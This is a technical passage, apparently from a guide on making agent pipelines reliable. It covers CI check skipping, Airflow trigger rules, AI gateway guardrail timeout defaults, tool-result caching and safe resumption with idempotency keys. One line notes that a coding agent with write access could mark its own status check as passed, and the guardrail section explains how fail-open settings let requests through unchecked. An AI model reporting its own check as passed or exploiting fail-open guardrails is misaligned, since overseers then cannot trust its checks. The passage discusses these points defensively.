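  needs: [build, scan]
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  steps:
    - if: needs.build.result != 'success' || needs.scan.result != 'success'
      run: exit 1
```

The reliability of a required check also depends on who can report its result. GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. A coding agent with write access could report its own check as passed, unless the owner accepts that check only from a particular app.

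CircleCI, a company that runs similar jobs for GitHub users, planned to start reporting skipped jobs as successful in April 2025, as GitHub does, but postponed the change after user feedback (CircleCI's *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success*). It later dropped the plan and decided to report nothing for a skipped job, so that nobody can bypass a required check by skipping it (CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*). This is safer, but a required job skipped for a good reason, for example because the change only corrects a typo in the manual, can now hold up the merge.

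### Skipped checks in Apache Airflow

Apache Airflow, an open-source program for running scheduled pipelines, records a skip as a separate state and lets the builder decide what follows. Each task has a trigger rule, which looks at the tasks directly before it. If the email in the revenue pipeline comes directly after the check, the rules in Astronomer's *Apache Airflow® trigger rules* work out like this:

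| Trigger rule on the email | Check succeeded | Check failed | Check skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all_success` (default) | Sends | Doesn't send | Doesn't send |
| `none_failed` | Sends | Doesn't send | Sends |
| `none_skipped` | Sends | Sends | Doesn't send |
| `all_done` | Sends | Sends | Sends |

Only the default rule is suitable for a safety check. If the check is skipped, Airflow also skips the email and any later task that uses the default rule. The finance director doesn't get the email, but the run still shows as a success because Airflow counts a run as successful if its final tasks either succeeded or were skipped.

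Builders often have a good reason to change the default rule, `all_success`. When a pipeline branches, at least one branch is normally skipped, so a task that joins the branches would never run under that rule. Apache Airflow's documentation advises against using it after a branch, and its example uses `none_failed_min_one_success`, which requires at least one success and no failures. If the conversion and the check both lead directly to the email under this rule, the email is sent when the conversion succeeds and the check is skipped. The fix is to join the branches before the check, make the check the email's only direct predecessor, and keep the default rule for the email.

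A rule's name doesn't reliably indicate whether the next task will run after a check is skipped. DataCerealz, an Airflow user, reported that `all_done_min_one_success` should count a skipped task as done, according to the release notes, but that version 3.1.1 skipped the next task. A short test with a deliberately skipped check shows how the version in use behaves.

### What AI gateways do when a guardrail times out

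An AI gateway passes requests from applications to language models. It can first send each request to a guardrail, a service that checks for problems such as leaked passwords or text meant to hijack the model. Guardrails can also check the model's reply.

Products differ in what they do by default when a guardrail doesn't answer. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has different defaults for different guardrails, as LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* and LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* show. The gateways Portkey, Apache APISIX and LangWatch also differ, and according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the outcome depends on another setting. The remaining rows below come from the guardrail makers Fiddler and Mend and from NeuralTrust's *Portkey*, which describes a plugin for the Portkey gateway.

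| Guardrail | Default if it gives no answer |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, generic interface | Block |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | Block after 10 seconds |
| LiteLLM with Cygnal | Let through after 30 seconds |
| Portkey with a customer's own guardrail | Let through after 3 seconds |
| NeuralTrust's plugin for Portkey | Block after 5 seconds |
| Cloudflare | Block if a category is set to "block", let through if set to "flag" |
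| Apache APISIX with Lakera | Block |
| LangWatch, checks on replies | Block |
| Fiddler, checks inside its own service | Let through after 12 seconds |
| Mend | Let through |

When a guardrail is unavailable, LiteLLM's generic interface blocks requests by default because a guardrail is usually a security control. LiteLLM describes letting them through as a complete bypass. TrueFoundry, another gateway, used to let requests through to keep applications available, according to its older documentation. Its customers can now choose among three strategies. "Audit" never blocks, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through if the guardrail fails, and "Enforce" blocks in both cases. TrueFoundry suggests introducing them in that order.

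A fail-closed setting in one layer may not cover failures in another. When a check inside Fiddler's service times out, the service by default still returns the HTTP success code 200 with an ordinary verdict. LiteLLM receives no error, so its setting to block on errors doesn't apply. To fail closed throughout, a builder has to configure both LiteLLM and Fiddler.

According to NeuralTrust, Portkey's gateway similarly treats a check that ends in an error as passed unless the builder sets `failOnError`. NeuralTrust's plugin therefore reports an outage as a rejection, with no error attached. But unless the builder also sets `deny: true`, Portkey records the failed check and still returns the model's answer. NeuralTrust sells its own gateway, but its account fits Portkey's documented behaviour on timeouts.

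Some guardrails fail open only for certain errors. With the permissive setting for Prisma AIRS, LiteLLM lets requests through after timeouts, network errors, server errors and rate limits, and marks them `unscanned` in a response header. It still blocks requests when the password is wrong or the profile is invalid, which makes sense because those faults last until someone fixes them and would leave the check off indefinitely. But the errors that let requests through are also the ones an outsider is most likely to be able to cause. NeuralTrust's permissive setting is narrower and still blocks requests when the guardrail returns a "too many requests" error.

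A check can also finish too late to block a reply. When a model streams its reply, the first words reach the user in about a second, but Fiddler's check can take twelve seconds. By default, the instruction to block then arrives after the user has received the text.

### What failing closed costs

Every check that fails closed adds its own downtime to the pipeline's. With four independent checks that each work 99.5% of the time, about 2% of runs stop, and nearly all of those runs are harmless. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests among those that arrive during an outage, *H* the harm of letting one through, and *D* the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Failing closed is better when

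*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, *H* has to be more than 999 times *D*. If people cause outages on purpose, the share of requests that are harmful may be far higher during outages. If that share is one in 20, *H* only has to be more than 19 times *D*.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Fire-exit doors unlock when the power fails because trapping people inside is worse than letting somebody in. Similarly, a hospital pipeline that holds back an urgent alert because its content filter is down risks more harm than it prevents. Failing closed also lets an attacker stop the service by taking down the check.

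Staff work around checks that keep stopping them. If a scanner outage stalls a team's releases every week, the team has a strong reason to remove the scanner from the required list, and may never put it back. A limited override is safer. A named person lets one run through, the log records the override, and the permission expires automatically.

Builders can avoid some stoppages by making the check more reliable. LiteLLM can resend a timed-out check up to five times, though each attempt gets the full timeout. Builders can also add a second guardrail. In LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* example, a request that fails a fast filter goes to a stricter one and passes if that one approves it. For outages, the second check should run only when the first returns no result. Otherwise, a request that the first check rejected gets another chance to pass. Retrying the same check after a rejection has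 the same flaw.

### Choosing by reversibility and harm

Whether the pipeline should continue without the check depends on how easily the action can be undone and how much harm it could do if the check would have rejected it. If the action is easy to undo and the possible harm is small, the pipeline can continue, record that the check didn't run, and run it later. If the action is permanent and the possible harm is serious, the pipeline should wait for the check. In cases between these, the pipeline can often replace the action with one that is easier to undo, such as saving a message as a draft instead of sending it.

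In the revenue pipeline, reading the sales, fetching the rate and converting the total change nothing outside the run, so they can go ahead during an outage. The email is different because nobody can reliably call it back, and the right response depends on which check is missing:

| Check that did not run | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | A typo reaches the finance director | Send the email and log the missing check |
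| Comparison with the previous quarter | The director acts on a wrong total before a correction arrives | Save a draft and ask a person |
| Recipient's permission to see unpublished figures | Confidential figures leave the company | Send nothing until the lookup works |

If nobody reviews the draft before the deadline, the pipeline can notify the director that the figure is late and why, without including the figure.

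An approval also has to apply to the version of the email that goes out. GitHub accepts required checks only for the latest version of a change, and the pipeline needs the same rule. If someone edits the total or adds a recipient while the draft is waiting, the checks have to run again.

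## Skipping a step because its result already exists

An approval that holds for one version of an email is a stored result with a condition attached. A pipeline can reuse the results of other steps in the same way by storing them in a cache. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 40% of the tool calls in a set of movie-recommendation tasks repeated an earlier call, so a cache can avoid many calls. The danger is that an outdated result still has the right format, arrives in milliseconds and raises no error.

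Prompt caching by model providers carries no such risk. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider reuses its computation on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, while the model still writes a new answer.

### What goes into the cache key

A cache stores each result under a key and returns it to later calls with the same key. The key must therefore include everything, except the passage of time, that could make two calls return different results.

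| Part of the key | What can happen in the revenue pipeline without it |
|---|---|
| Arguments | A request for the third quarter returns the second quarter's sales |
| User and permissions | A manager who may see only European sales gets the worldwide total from the finance director's run |
| Tool version | The rate tool now returns dollars per euro, but the cache still supplies euros per dollar |
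| Model and prompt version | The prompt for the covering note now asks about net sales, and the pipeline reuses a note about gross sales |

The harness should first write the arguments in a standard form, so that "from USD to EUR" and "to EUR from USD" give the same key. It also has to replace relative dates with actual dates. "Last quarter" means January to March on June 30 and April to June a day later, but a key that contains the phrase matches on both days.

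A key can also contain too much. If it includes the run's ID or the current time, no two calls match and no result is reused. A separate key for each user is safe but wasteful when 50 people have the same permissions. They can share results if the key includes their permission group, as long as the harness looks up each person's current group at every call.

Providers don't always announce changes to a tool, so a builder can put their own version number in the cache key and raise it after any change, which abandons all the old entries at once. A cache for coding agents in *Local-Splitter* (2026) separates entries by project and has a "do not cache" flag for sensitive requests.

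### Time to live and explicit invalidation

A matching key shows that the pipeline has already run the step with the same inputs, but the stored result may be out of date. The simplest way to handle this is to give each result a time to live.

The right age limit depends on the use as well as on the data. AWS's *Caching Best Practices* gives the example of a shop that can show browsing customers a price that is a few minutes old but needs the authoritative price at checkout. An hour-old exchange rate may be fine for a dashboard but too old for an invoice. It makes sense to store the fetch time and let each step set its own maximum age.

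A stored result can also depend on other stored results. If the pipeline keeps the exchange rate for an hour and the converted total for another hour, the total can be based on a rate that is two hours old. To prevent this, a derived result should expire no later than the first of its inputs to expire.

Explicit invalidation removes a result when its source changes, however recent the result is. Many databases publish a stream of changes, and Cloudcraft's *Caching on AWS 101* suggests subscribing to it. When somebody corrects an order, the database publishes the change and the pipeline discards the stored total within seconds. If the message is lost, the old total stays, so an entry also needs a time to live. A race can also bring the old total back. A run reads it, pauses while the correction and the invalidation go through, and then stores it after the cache has been cleared. Storing the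 data's version number with the total lets the harness reject that late write.

### How ToolCaching decides what to store

Setting cache lifetimes by hand for hundreds of tools is tedious. In ToolCaching, the model that requests a tool call also labels it as a query or a command and suggests how long the result will stay valid. The prompt gives default lifetimes: zero for commands, 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for calculations and 3,600 for static knowledge.

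ToolCaching then applies fixed rules to decide what to store. It never stores the result of a command, because a repeated request to send an email, for example, should send another email. It stores the result of a query only if the lifetime is more than 60 seconds, so at the default settings it never stores real-time data. Zhai and colleagues chose not to let the model make the final decision, since that could produce inconsistent results.

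When space is short, ToolCaching favours results that are slow or expensive to get, small, and likely to last. It gives each a value

*v* = 0.8 × latency + 0.2 × (cost / size) − 0.2 × e^(−lifetime/τ),

where latency, cost and size are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and τ is the average lifetime of stored results. Results worth little are less likely to get in and more likely to be removed.

On three artificial workloads of 1,000 requests, ToolCaching had a hit rate (the share of requests answered from the cache) up to 11% higher than two simpler policies. On one of these workloads, total latency was up to 17.3% lower. The average time fell from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds (34%) on the movie tasks, and from 15.9 to 12.2 seconds on a set of factual questions. The 34% reduction is relative to having no cache, although the abstract presents it as a gain over standard policies.

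Zhai and colleagues didn't measure how many reused results were out of date. They compared the model's labels with human ones on 50 requests, and the model got 49 of the query-or-command labels and 46 of the lifetimes right. The human lifetimes were also estimates, so the comparison tests whether the model sorts requests sensibly but provides little evidence about whether the results stay valid. The one wrong query-or-command label could matter more, because if the model mistook a command for a query, ToolCaching might report a second email as sent without sending it.

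The cache key is the weakest part of the design for a pipeline with private data, because it contains only the tool's name and arguments. ToolCaching uses the user's identity to decide what to store but leaves it out of the key. One of the paper's example queries reads the latest message in a mailbox. If two users make that request with the same arguments and the model suggests a lifetime of five minutes, the second user can get the first user's message.

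There is good reason to let code decide whether to reuse an earlier result. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which an earlier tool result might be out of date, and compared their choices to reuse it or call the tool again with those of human annotators. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing scores 50%. The timestamps mostly made models call tools more often, whether or not a new call was needed. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning mentioned a timestamp less than 4% of the time. Detailed rules in the prompt helped a few models noticeably, and newer models may do better, but a harness can compare two times in one line of code.

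### How often a reused value is out of date

Suppose a value changes at random, *r* times a day on average. By the time a stored copy reaches age *a*, the chance that the value has changed is 1 − e^(−*ra*). If the pipeline keeps each copy for time *T* and reuses it at evenly spread ages, the average over all those ages is

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

When *rT* is small, this is close to *rT*/2. The table is for a value that changes once a day on average and a pipeline that needs it 240 times a day, at random moments. The last column is for runs that reuse ten such values, each changing independently.

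| Time to live | Calls to the service per day | Reuses that are stale | Runs with at least one stale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 131 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 22 | 2% | 19% |
| 6 hours | 4 | 12% | 71% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 37% | 99% |

Keeping the value for an hour removes 91% of the calls. Keeping it for a day saves another 21 calls but makes stale reuses about 18 times as common. The last column is more worrying for a long pipeline, because a lifetime that seems to keep the risk low for each value can still leave a high risk of a stale value somewhere in the run. To keep stale values out of 99% of runs, the builder would have to cut the lifetime to about three minutes.

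The formula assumes evenly spread ages, but scheduled runs can make them uneven. If a run starts every 55 minutes and the time to live is an hour, every second run reuses a value that is 55 minutes old, and 3.7% of the reuses are stale.

Many values change on a schedule. If a central bank publishes its rate once per working day, the pipeline can keep the rate until the next publication is due, which works better than a fixed lifetime. A market rate changes every few seconds, so a reused value is nearly always stale, though usually by a tiny amount. Whether the pipeline can reuse it for an hour depends on whether the rate can move enough in that time to push the final figure outside its tolerance.

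### Timestamps, hashes and the example of build systems

Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades in build systems, which turn source code into working programs. A large build can have thousands of steps, and most of their results are still valid after a small edit.

Make, which Stuart Feldman wrote at Bell Labs in 1976, reruns a step if any of the step's listed input files has a later modification timestamp than the output. This is fast because Make doesn't have to open the files. But a timestamp records only when a file was written, not what is in it.

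Bazel, a newer build system from Google, stores each step's output under a cache key. It computes the key from the command the step runs and the hashes of all the declared inputs, which are short fingerprints of the files' contents. Any change to an input produces a new key with nothing stored under it, so Bazel can reuse an output it finds under the current key without separately checking whether it is still valid.

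Suppose the revenue pipeline reads its orders from a file and has a stored total that is 30 minutes old. The three tests give different answers:

| What happened since then | Age limit of one hour | Timestamps | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody corrected an order | Reuses a wrong total | Reruns | Reruns |
| Somebody saved the file again without changes | Reuses | Reruns needlessly | Reuses |
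| Somebody restored an older file, with its old timestamp | Reuses a wrong total | Reuses a wrong total | Reruns |
| An input that nobody had listed changed | Reuses a wrong total for 30 more minutes | Reuses a wrong total indefinitely | Reuses a wrong total indefinitely |

Hashes work best as long as the list of inputs is complete. Age is a cruder test, but it is the only one of the three that eventually corrects for a change in an unlisted input, so it is worth keeping as a second limit. Bazel can run each step in a sandbox that hides undeclared files, so a step that needs one fails instead of producing a result with a hidden dependency. According to its documentation, however, Bazel doesn't track compilers installed outside the project, so two machines with different compilers can end up sharing a wrong result. A pipeline has the same problem when a provider changes its tool without notice.

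Hashing also helps when a step does rerun. If somebody corrects the spelling of a customer's name, the step that reads the orders runs again, but its total is still $500,000. The conversion step's input hasn't changed, so its stored result is still valid.

The method is harder to apply to outside services. To hash the current exchange rate, for example, the pipeline would have to fetch it, which is the call it was meant to skip. Some web services attach a version label, called an ETag, to each reply. The pipeline can send the label back with its next request, and the service returns "not modified" if nothing has changed. This reduces data transfer and later computation, but it still requires a call and fails when the service is down.

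### Keeping a result until something it read has changed

A build system needs a task's inputs listed in advance, which is impossible for an agent that picks its inputs as it goes. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose that the harness instead record everything a task observes through its starting inputs and tool calls, which together form the task's "read set". The task's result would stay valid as long as nothing in the read set had changed.

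One of their examples shows why a plan is a poor substitute for such a record. Several agents are removing an outdated feature from Django, a web framework. One agent deletes a stored attribute that another agent's part of the code reads, a dependency the plan didn't list. Both agents finish successfully, and the conflict appears only when the final tests fail.

If a sales query returns 1,200 third-quarter orders and somebody then adds one more, the total is wrong even though none of the 1,200 rows has changed. The read set therefore has to include the search condition, "all orders in the third quarter", as well as the rows that met it. Mraz and colleagues suggest treating an agent's searches this way, but they leave open how finely to track reads. If the harness records whole files, an edit to one line invalidates results that never depended on that line.

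They haven't built or tested this way of reusing results. They also ask when an agent's stored result can be reused, because a new run might read different things and reach a different conclusion. For a model's judgements, such as whether a run has failed, *TrajectoryDB* (2026) adds that the record should include the judge model's configuration and the exact question, since changing either may change the verdict.

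Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, built and tested a stricter rule for reusing results while training coding and other agents. An agent might display the file `foo.py`, edit it, and display it again. The two display commands are identical, so a cache keyed only on the tool and its arguments returns the old text the second time. TVCACHE reuses a result only if the run's entire sequence of tool calls up to that point matches an earlier run. The average hit rate was 14% to 25% on command-line tasks and 64% on video tasks, and the median command-line call became up to 6.9 times faster. The agents learned as well as they did without the cache.

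This works because every training run starts from the same isolated copy of the system, and only the agent's calls change it. In the revenue pipeline, the exchange rate changes without any tool call, so it may differ even when the call history is identical.

### Matching by similar meaning

All of these methods need identical keys, but people rarely phrase a question the same way twice. A semantic cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the nearest earlier question and returns the stored answer if the two questions are similar enough. *SpecBox* (2026) applies this to tool calls, matching each call only with earlier calls to the same tool.

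A small difference in wording can change the right answer. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that answers business questions. Questions about monthly active users "in Q1 2024" and "in Q1 2025" often have a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical, and so do questions about revenue growth and revenue decline. A cache that relied on similarity alone would have answered all 146 non-matching test questions with the answer to a different question. Rathore and colleagues chose those questions to be hard, so the result doesn't give an error rate for ordinary use.

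Tool calls are much like those hard cases because they tend to repeat the same words with a different date or name. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested shopping requests that differed only in such details, and every match made by GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache, was wrong.

Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, checked matches on larger collections. On two of them, chatbot requests and Quora questions, the cache answered 51–60% of questions, but only 2.1–3.9% of the sampled matches would have answered the new question. The threshold was loose (0.55), the researchers had removed exact repeats, which would have been correct matches, and the judge was a small language model with no human check. But a stricter threshold might not have helped much. Even among the closest tenth of matches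 in the chatbot collection, only 8.9% were good, because many requests shared a long template and differed in the text that followed it.

The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. When Kulkarni and colleagues switched to another model without adjusting the threshold, the cache matched every question to some stored answer, so an operator would have seen a 100% hit rate.

A more careful design called vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored answer and keeps errors, meaning disagreements with what the model would have answered, within a limit that the operator sets. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), vCache answered between 0.4% and 14% of questions under a 1% limit, depending on the collection. In tests for *Many Steps into One* (2026), 62–92% of the answers from a cache of this type were wrong. This was about the same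 error rate as the model's own, because the cache had stored the model's answers without checking them.

PayPal's system uses similarity only as a first filter. It then checks that the two questions concern the same things and the same period, require the same kind of analysis in the same direction, and don't need fresher data. If any check fails, the question goes through the full pipeline. On the 200 test questions, the system made no wrong matches and caught 47 of 54 rephrased questions. Matched questions were answered in 0.4 seconds instead of 3.4.

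A model can also translate each question into a standard form, which the cache then uses as an exact key. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) reports no false matches in 1,395 controlled queries. But on 63 deliberately ambiguous questions, the model chose the right standard form only 44.4% of the time, so the cache could have returned the answer to a different question. Most tool calls already have structured arguments, and for those an exact key built directly from the arguments is simpler and safer.

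### Using an expired result during an outage

If the exchange-rate service is down and the stored rate expired 20 minutes ago, the pipeline may do better with the old rate than with none. Web caches have a standard setting for this. For example, a server can mark a reply as fresh for an hour and usable for another day if requests for a new copy fail.

The second limit matters because a stored copy is more likely to be out of date the longer it is kept. For a value that changes once a day on average, the chance is 4% after an hour, 22% after six hours and 63% after a day. The person who uses the figure should set the limit, because they can say when an outdated rate would be worse than a delayed email.

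Reusing an expired result is reasonable when the value changes slowly and a small error does little harm, but it is a bad choice when the step exists to detect changes. If a recipient loses their job at noon, an "allowed" result stored that morning doesn't show that they still have permission. Similarly, yesterday's flight status won't show a cancellation made since then.

The result also has to include its age in a form that later steps can read. Without it, the finance director can't tell whether a rate was fetched this morning or yesterday, and the harness can't enforce the second limit. The age has to count from the original fetch, or it will reset to zero whenever the harness stores an expired rate again.

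If the cache goes down, AWS's *Design considerations* recommends continuing as if every lookup had found nothing, so that the outage doesn't break the application. That is fine for one quarterly pipeline, but with thousands of runs it could cause an overload like Amazon's, so the harness should also cap the number of direct calls.

### Stored errors, empty results and fallback outputs

A cache can make a short fault last for days. In an example from O'Reilly's *Common Problems*, a service that a website depends on fails briefly, and the site caches the error as if it were content, with a time to live of seven days. Half an hour later, visitors still see an error message, although the service is healthy, no alarm has gone off, and the monitoring shows only a small blip.

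Some of the usual remedies also fail when a faulty reply is stored. A retry that goes through the cache gets the same bad reply, and so does a harness that calls a service twice and keeps the second answer. Any call that the harness makes because a result may be wrong has to bypass the cache. One wrong reply stored for a day could also reach all 240 of that day's requests in the earlier example.

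Empty results are harder to handle than errors because they can be correct or mistaken. A query may return no orders because the customer is new or because a filter was misread. AWS allows a separate time to live for empty results. If it is set to one minute, the pipeline avoids repeating the same query many times a second, and a false "no orders" soon expires.

A subtler problem is that a pipeline can keep using a fallback's cached output after the main service recovers. Suppose the main rate service is down for ten minutes, so the pipeline uses the central bank's rate, and the harness stores it under the main service's key for 24 hours. The pipeline goes on using the substitute until the next day, and its log shows ordinary cache hits. The same thing can happen when a second language model answers in place of the first and the key names only the requested model.

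*CacheRL* (2026) keeps training runs going with a cache that returns a substitute when it has no exact match for a tool call. It first looks for a similar call, then falls back to any stored result from the same tool. The training process allows for the errors this introduces, but in a live pipeline the last step could return the exchange rate for yen when the request was for another currency.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, handles substitutes more safely. When its cache of real replies has no match, a language model simulates one. The program saves the simulated reply in a separate file and never adds it to the main cache, and researchers can later use that file to repeat the missed calls with the real service. A pipeline can apply the same rule at the point where it stores a rate:

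```
def store_rate(key, reply):
    if reply.is_error or not passes_checks(reply):
        return                                # never store a fault
    if reply.source != "rates":
        key = key + reply.source              # keep substitutes apart
    limit = 60 if reply.is_empty else 3600    # seconds
    cache.put(key, reply, fetched_at=reply.fetched_at, ttl=limit)
```

Since the central bank's rate now has its own key, the next run finds no saved rate from the main service and calls the service again. If the outage is over, that run uses the main service's rate as usual.

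## Resuming an interrupted run without repeating or losing actions

A run that resumes after a crash also depends on stored results, because it skips the steps that its record lists as done. If the record is wrong about a step that only reads data, such as an exchange rate, the run may fetch the data twice or use a slightly old value. If the record is wrong about an email or a payment, the run may send it twice or not at all.

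### What a checkpoint leaves out

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, compared the checkpoints of five agent systems.

| System | What a checkpoint stores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, steps still to run | Files, running processes |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | Files, running processes |
| Hermes | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Running processes, most of the conversation |
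| Cline | Project files and the matching place in the task history | Running processes, files outside the project |
| E2B | All files and memory in an isolated environment, including running processes | Everything outside that environment |

None of the five stores the state of outside systems. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't unsend an email, refund a payment or undo a change in somebody else's database.

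Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in total, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67.2% of the runs, some internal state that mattered to the task was different after the restore than at the checkpoint. E2B had no such cases, because it saves files and memory together.

In 70% of the runs with Hermes and Cline, restoring a checkpoint combined files and conversation from different moments. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and the tests pass. If the user then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation, the agent reads that the tests passed, although the restored code still has the bug.

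The restored record was missing an action taken on an outside service in only 2.3% of the runs. Few of the tasks involved such actions, so this figure is weak evidence about pipelines that send emails or payments.

### A crash between sending an email and recording it

Suppose the revenue pipeline sends its email, then crashes before recording that it did. The latest checkpoint lists the email as still to do, as it would if the crash had come just before sending. The resumed run can either send the email and risk a duplicate, or skip it and risk that the finance director never gets it.

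Recording the email as sent before sending it doesn't help, because a crash in between leaves a record of an email that was never sent. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and deliberately interrupted each one at the worst possible point, between the action and the record. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. The test shows that neither order is safe, but it doesn't measure how often such crashes happen.

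The gap between an action and its record can be long. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after a node has finished. If one node pays an invoice and then fetches the receipt, the gap lasts until the receipt arrives. If the receipt request fails, the resumed run can pay again under the same approval. Giving the payment its own node shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

When a run has no way to find out what happened, the choice depends on the harm of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the action took place, *D* the harm of doing it twice and *M* the harm of never doing it. Repeating the action is better when

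(1 − *p*) × *M* > *p* × *D*.

If there is a 90% chance that an action already happened, repeating it is justified only if a missing action would be more than nine times as harmful as a duplicate. That may be true of an urgent alert but is rarely true of a payment.

### How an idempotency key works

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but paying it is not. An idempotency key lets a service recognise a repeated request, so that the harness can safely send it again:

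1. Before the first attempt, the harness gives the action an ID, such as `q3-revenue-email`. It saves the ID and the complete request in a ledger, a lasting list of actions.
2. It derives a key from that entry and sends the key with the request.
3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service carries out the action and stores the key with its reply.
4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the saved request again with the same key.
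5. The service finds the key and returns the stored reply without acting again. If the key matches but the request differs, it returns an error.

The key must stay the same across attempts and differ between actions. A new random key for each attempt would not prevent a repeat, while a key based only on the recipient would block next quarter's email. In the third step, the service has to save the action and the key in one transaction, or a crash between the two writes would create the same gap on its side. Some services delete old keys, so a run that resumes a week later may no longer have this protection. The key also has no effect if the service ignores it, as many mail servers do.

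### What remains broken when duplicates stop

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how much such keys contribute to recovery. Xu built a program to run agents' actions and a target system with three operations: adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case to a new state. The target recorded what had happened separately from the program's ledger. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after an action, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The inputs were 96 saved model responses from 24 cases.

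The full version combined keys, a ledger and reconciliation (querying the target after a crash to check whether the action took place). The first results column below covers crashes and duplicate deliveries, and the other two cover crashes or failed ledger updates after the action.

| Version | Action repeated | Action happened, but the ledger has no final record | Program can't tell whether it happened |
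|---|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions | 58.5% | 100% | 34% |
| Full version without the ledger | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Full version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every version that used keys avoided duplicates. But without reconciliation, the program had a record only of starting an action. A company could therefore have made exactly one payment without knowing whether it had paid. Removing the ledger also reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200.

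Some of these differences follow from the design, since a program without a ledger can't write a final record to one. Comparing the last two rows is more informative because those versions differ only in reconciliation.

In a follow-up test, the target's reply got lost or arrived late. The simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 each moved a case to a new state. The target allowed that move only from the expected previous state, so it rejected the second attempt. A precondition like this can prevent a duplicate even without a key.

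The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. On Windows, the median time per action was about 91 milliseconds longer, which is trivial for a quarterly email but could matter for a busy service. The full version also did not mark an action as complete until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu forced those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

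The zeros in the table show that the mechanisms worked in one program with one cooperative target. They don't estimate failure rates in real use, because the thousands of trials reused the same 24 cases. Xu also replayed saved responses, so the study doesn't cover a model that writes a different request after a crash.

### A contract for resuming, and five frameworks that differ

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested existing frameworks against a contract with six properties:

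| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state, not from its starting values |
| Effect exactly-once | No completed action happens again |
| Fork determinism | A new answer to an earlier question produces that answer's result |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects malformed state with an error and doesn't save it |
| Consume-once | One approval counts once, even if it arrives twice |
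| Recovery determinism | Identical records lead to identical choices about what to skip |

The contract also requires runs to finish eventually, because a framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six properties.

Khan first described a correct system in TLA+, a language that lets a program check every state a design can reach. The checker found no violation in 7.4 million states, and a machine-checked proof extends the result to runs of any size. This shows that one design can satisfy the whole contract, but not that any existing framework does. To test existing frameworks, Khan ran small workflows without a language model, crashed them at chosen points and counted the actions independently of the framework's own records.

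| Framework | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated a completed step |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated work done before a wait in one of two usage patterns, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Refused to resume after a crash inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing |

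In Khan's test, CrewAI's checkpoint feature ran a completed step a second time, although its documentation says completed work is not repeated. The counter in the final state was still correct because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have been charged twice and the run's records would have looked normal.

LangChain states that a resumed LangGraph run doesn't repeat successful nodes. Khan found this true when a step raised an error and the same process tried again, but not when the process died. In one small workflow that saved data five times, killing it after any of the first four saves led to repeated work.

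One approval can also run the same action several times if several processes deliver it at once, such as when a queue sends it twice. With two processes, LangGraph ran the approved action twice in all ten attempts. With 16 processes delivering the approval together, it ran the action 16 times. The approval stayed open while the approved step ran, so a slow model call in that step gave duplicates more time to arrive. A reply in bharatnpti's LangChain forum thread, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, confirms that LangGraph's own tests for storage systems use a single writer, so a storage system can pass them all and still be unsafe with several.

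### An edited approval that LangGraph ignored

Khan also tested real models. In one test, a LangGraph agent paused for approval before using a tool. After the approval, the tool ran once with the value 10. Khan then returned to the same checkpoint and resumed with an edited decision. The agent repeated its first answer word for word, and the tool ran again with the value 10. This happened in all 80 repetitions, 40 with each of two Claude models.

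In the revenue pipeline, a manager might approve an email with a total of €450,000, notice a mistake and go back to change the decision. The finance director would then get the €450,000 email a second time.

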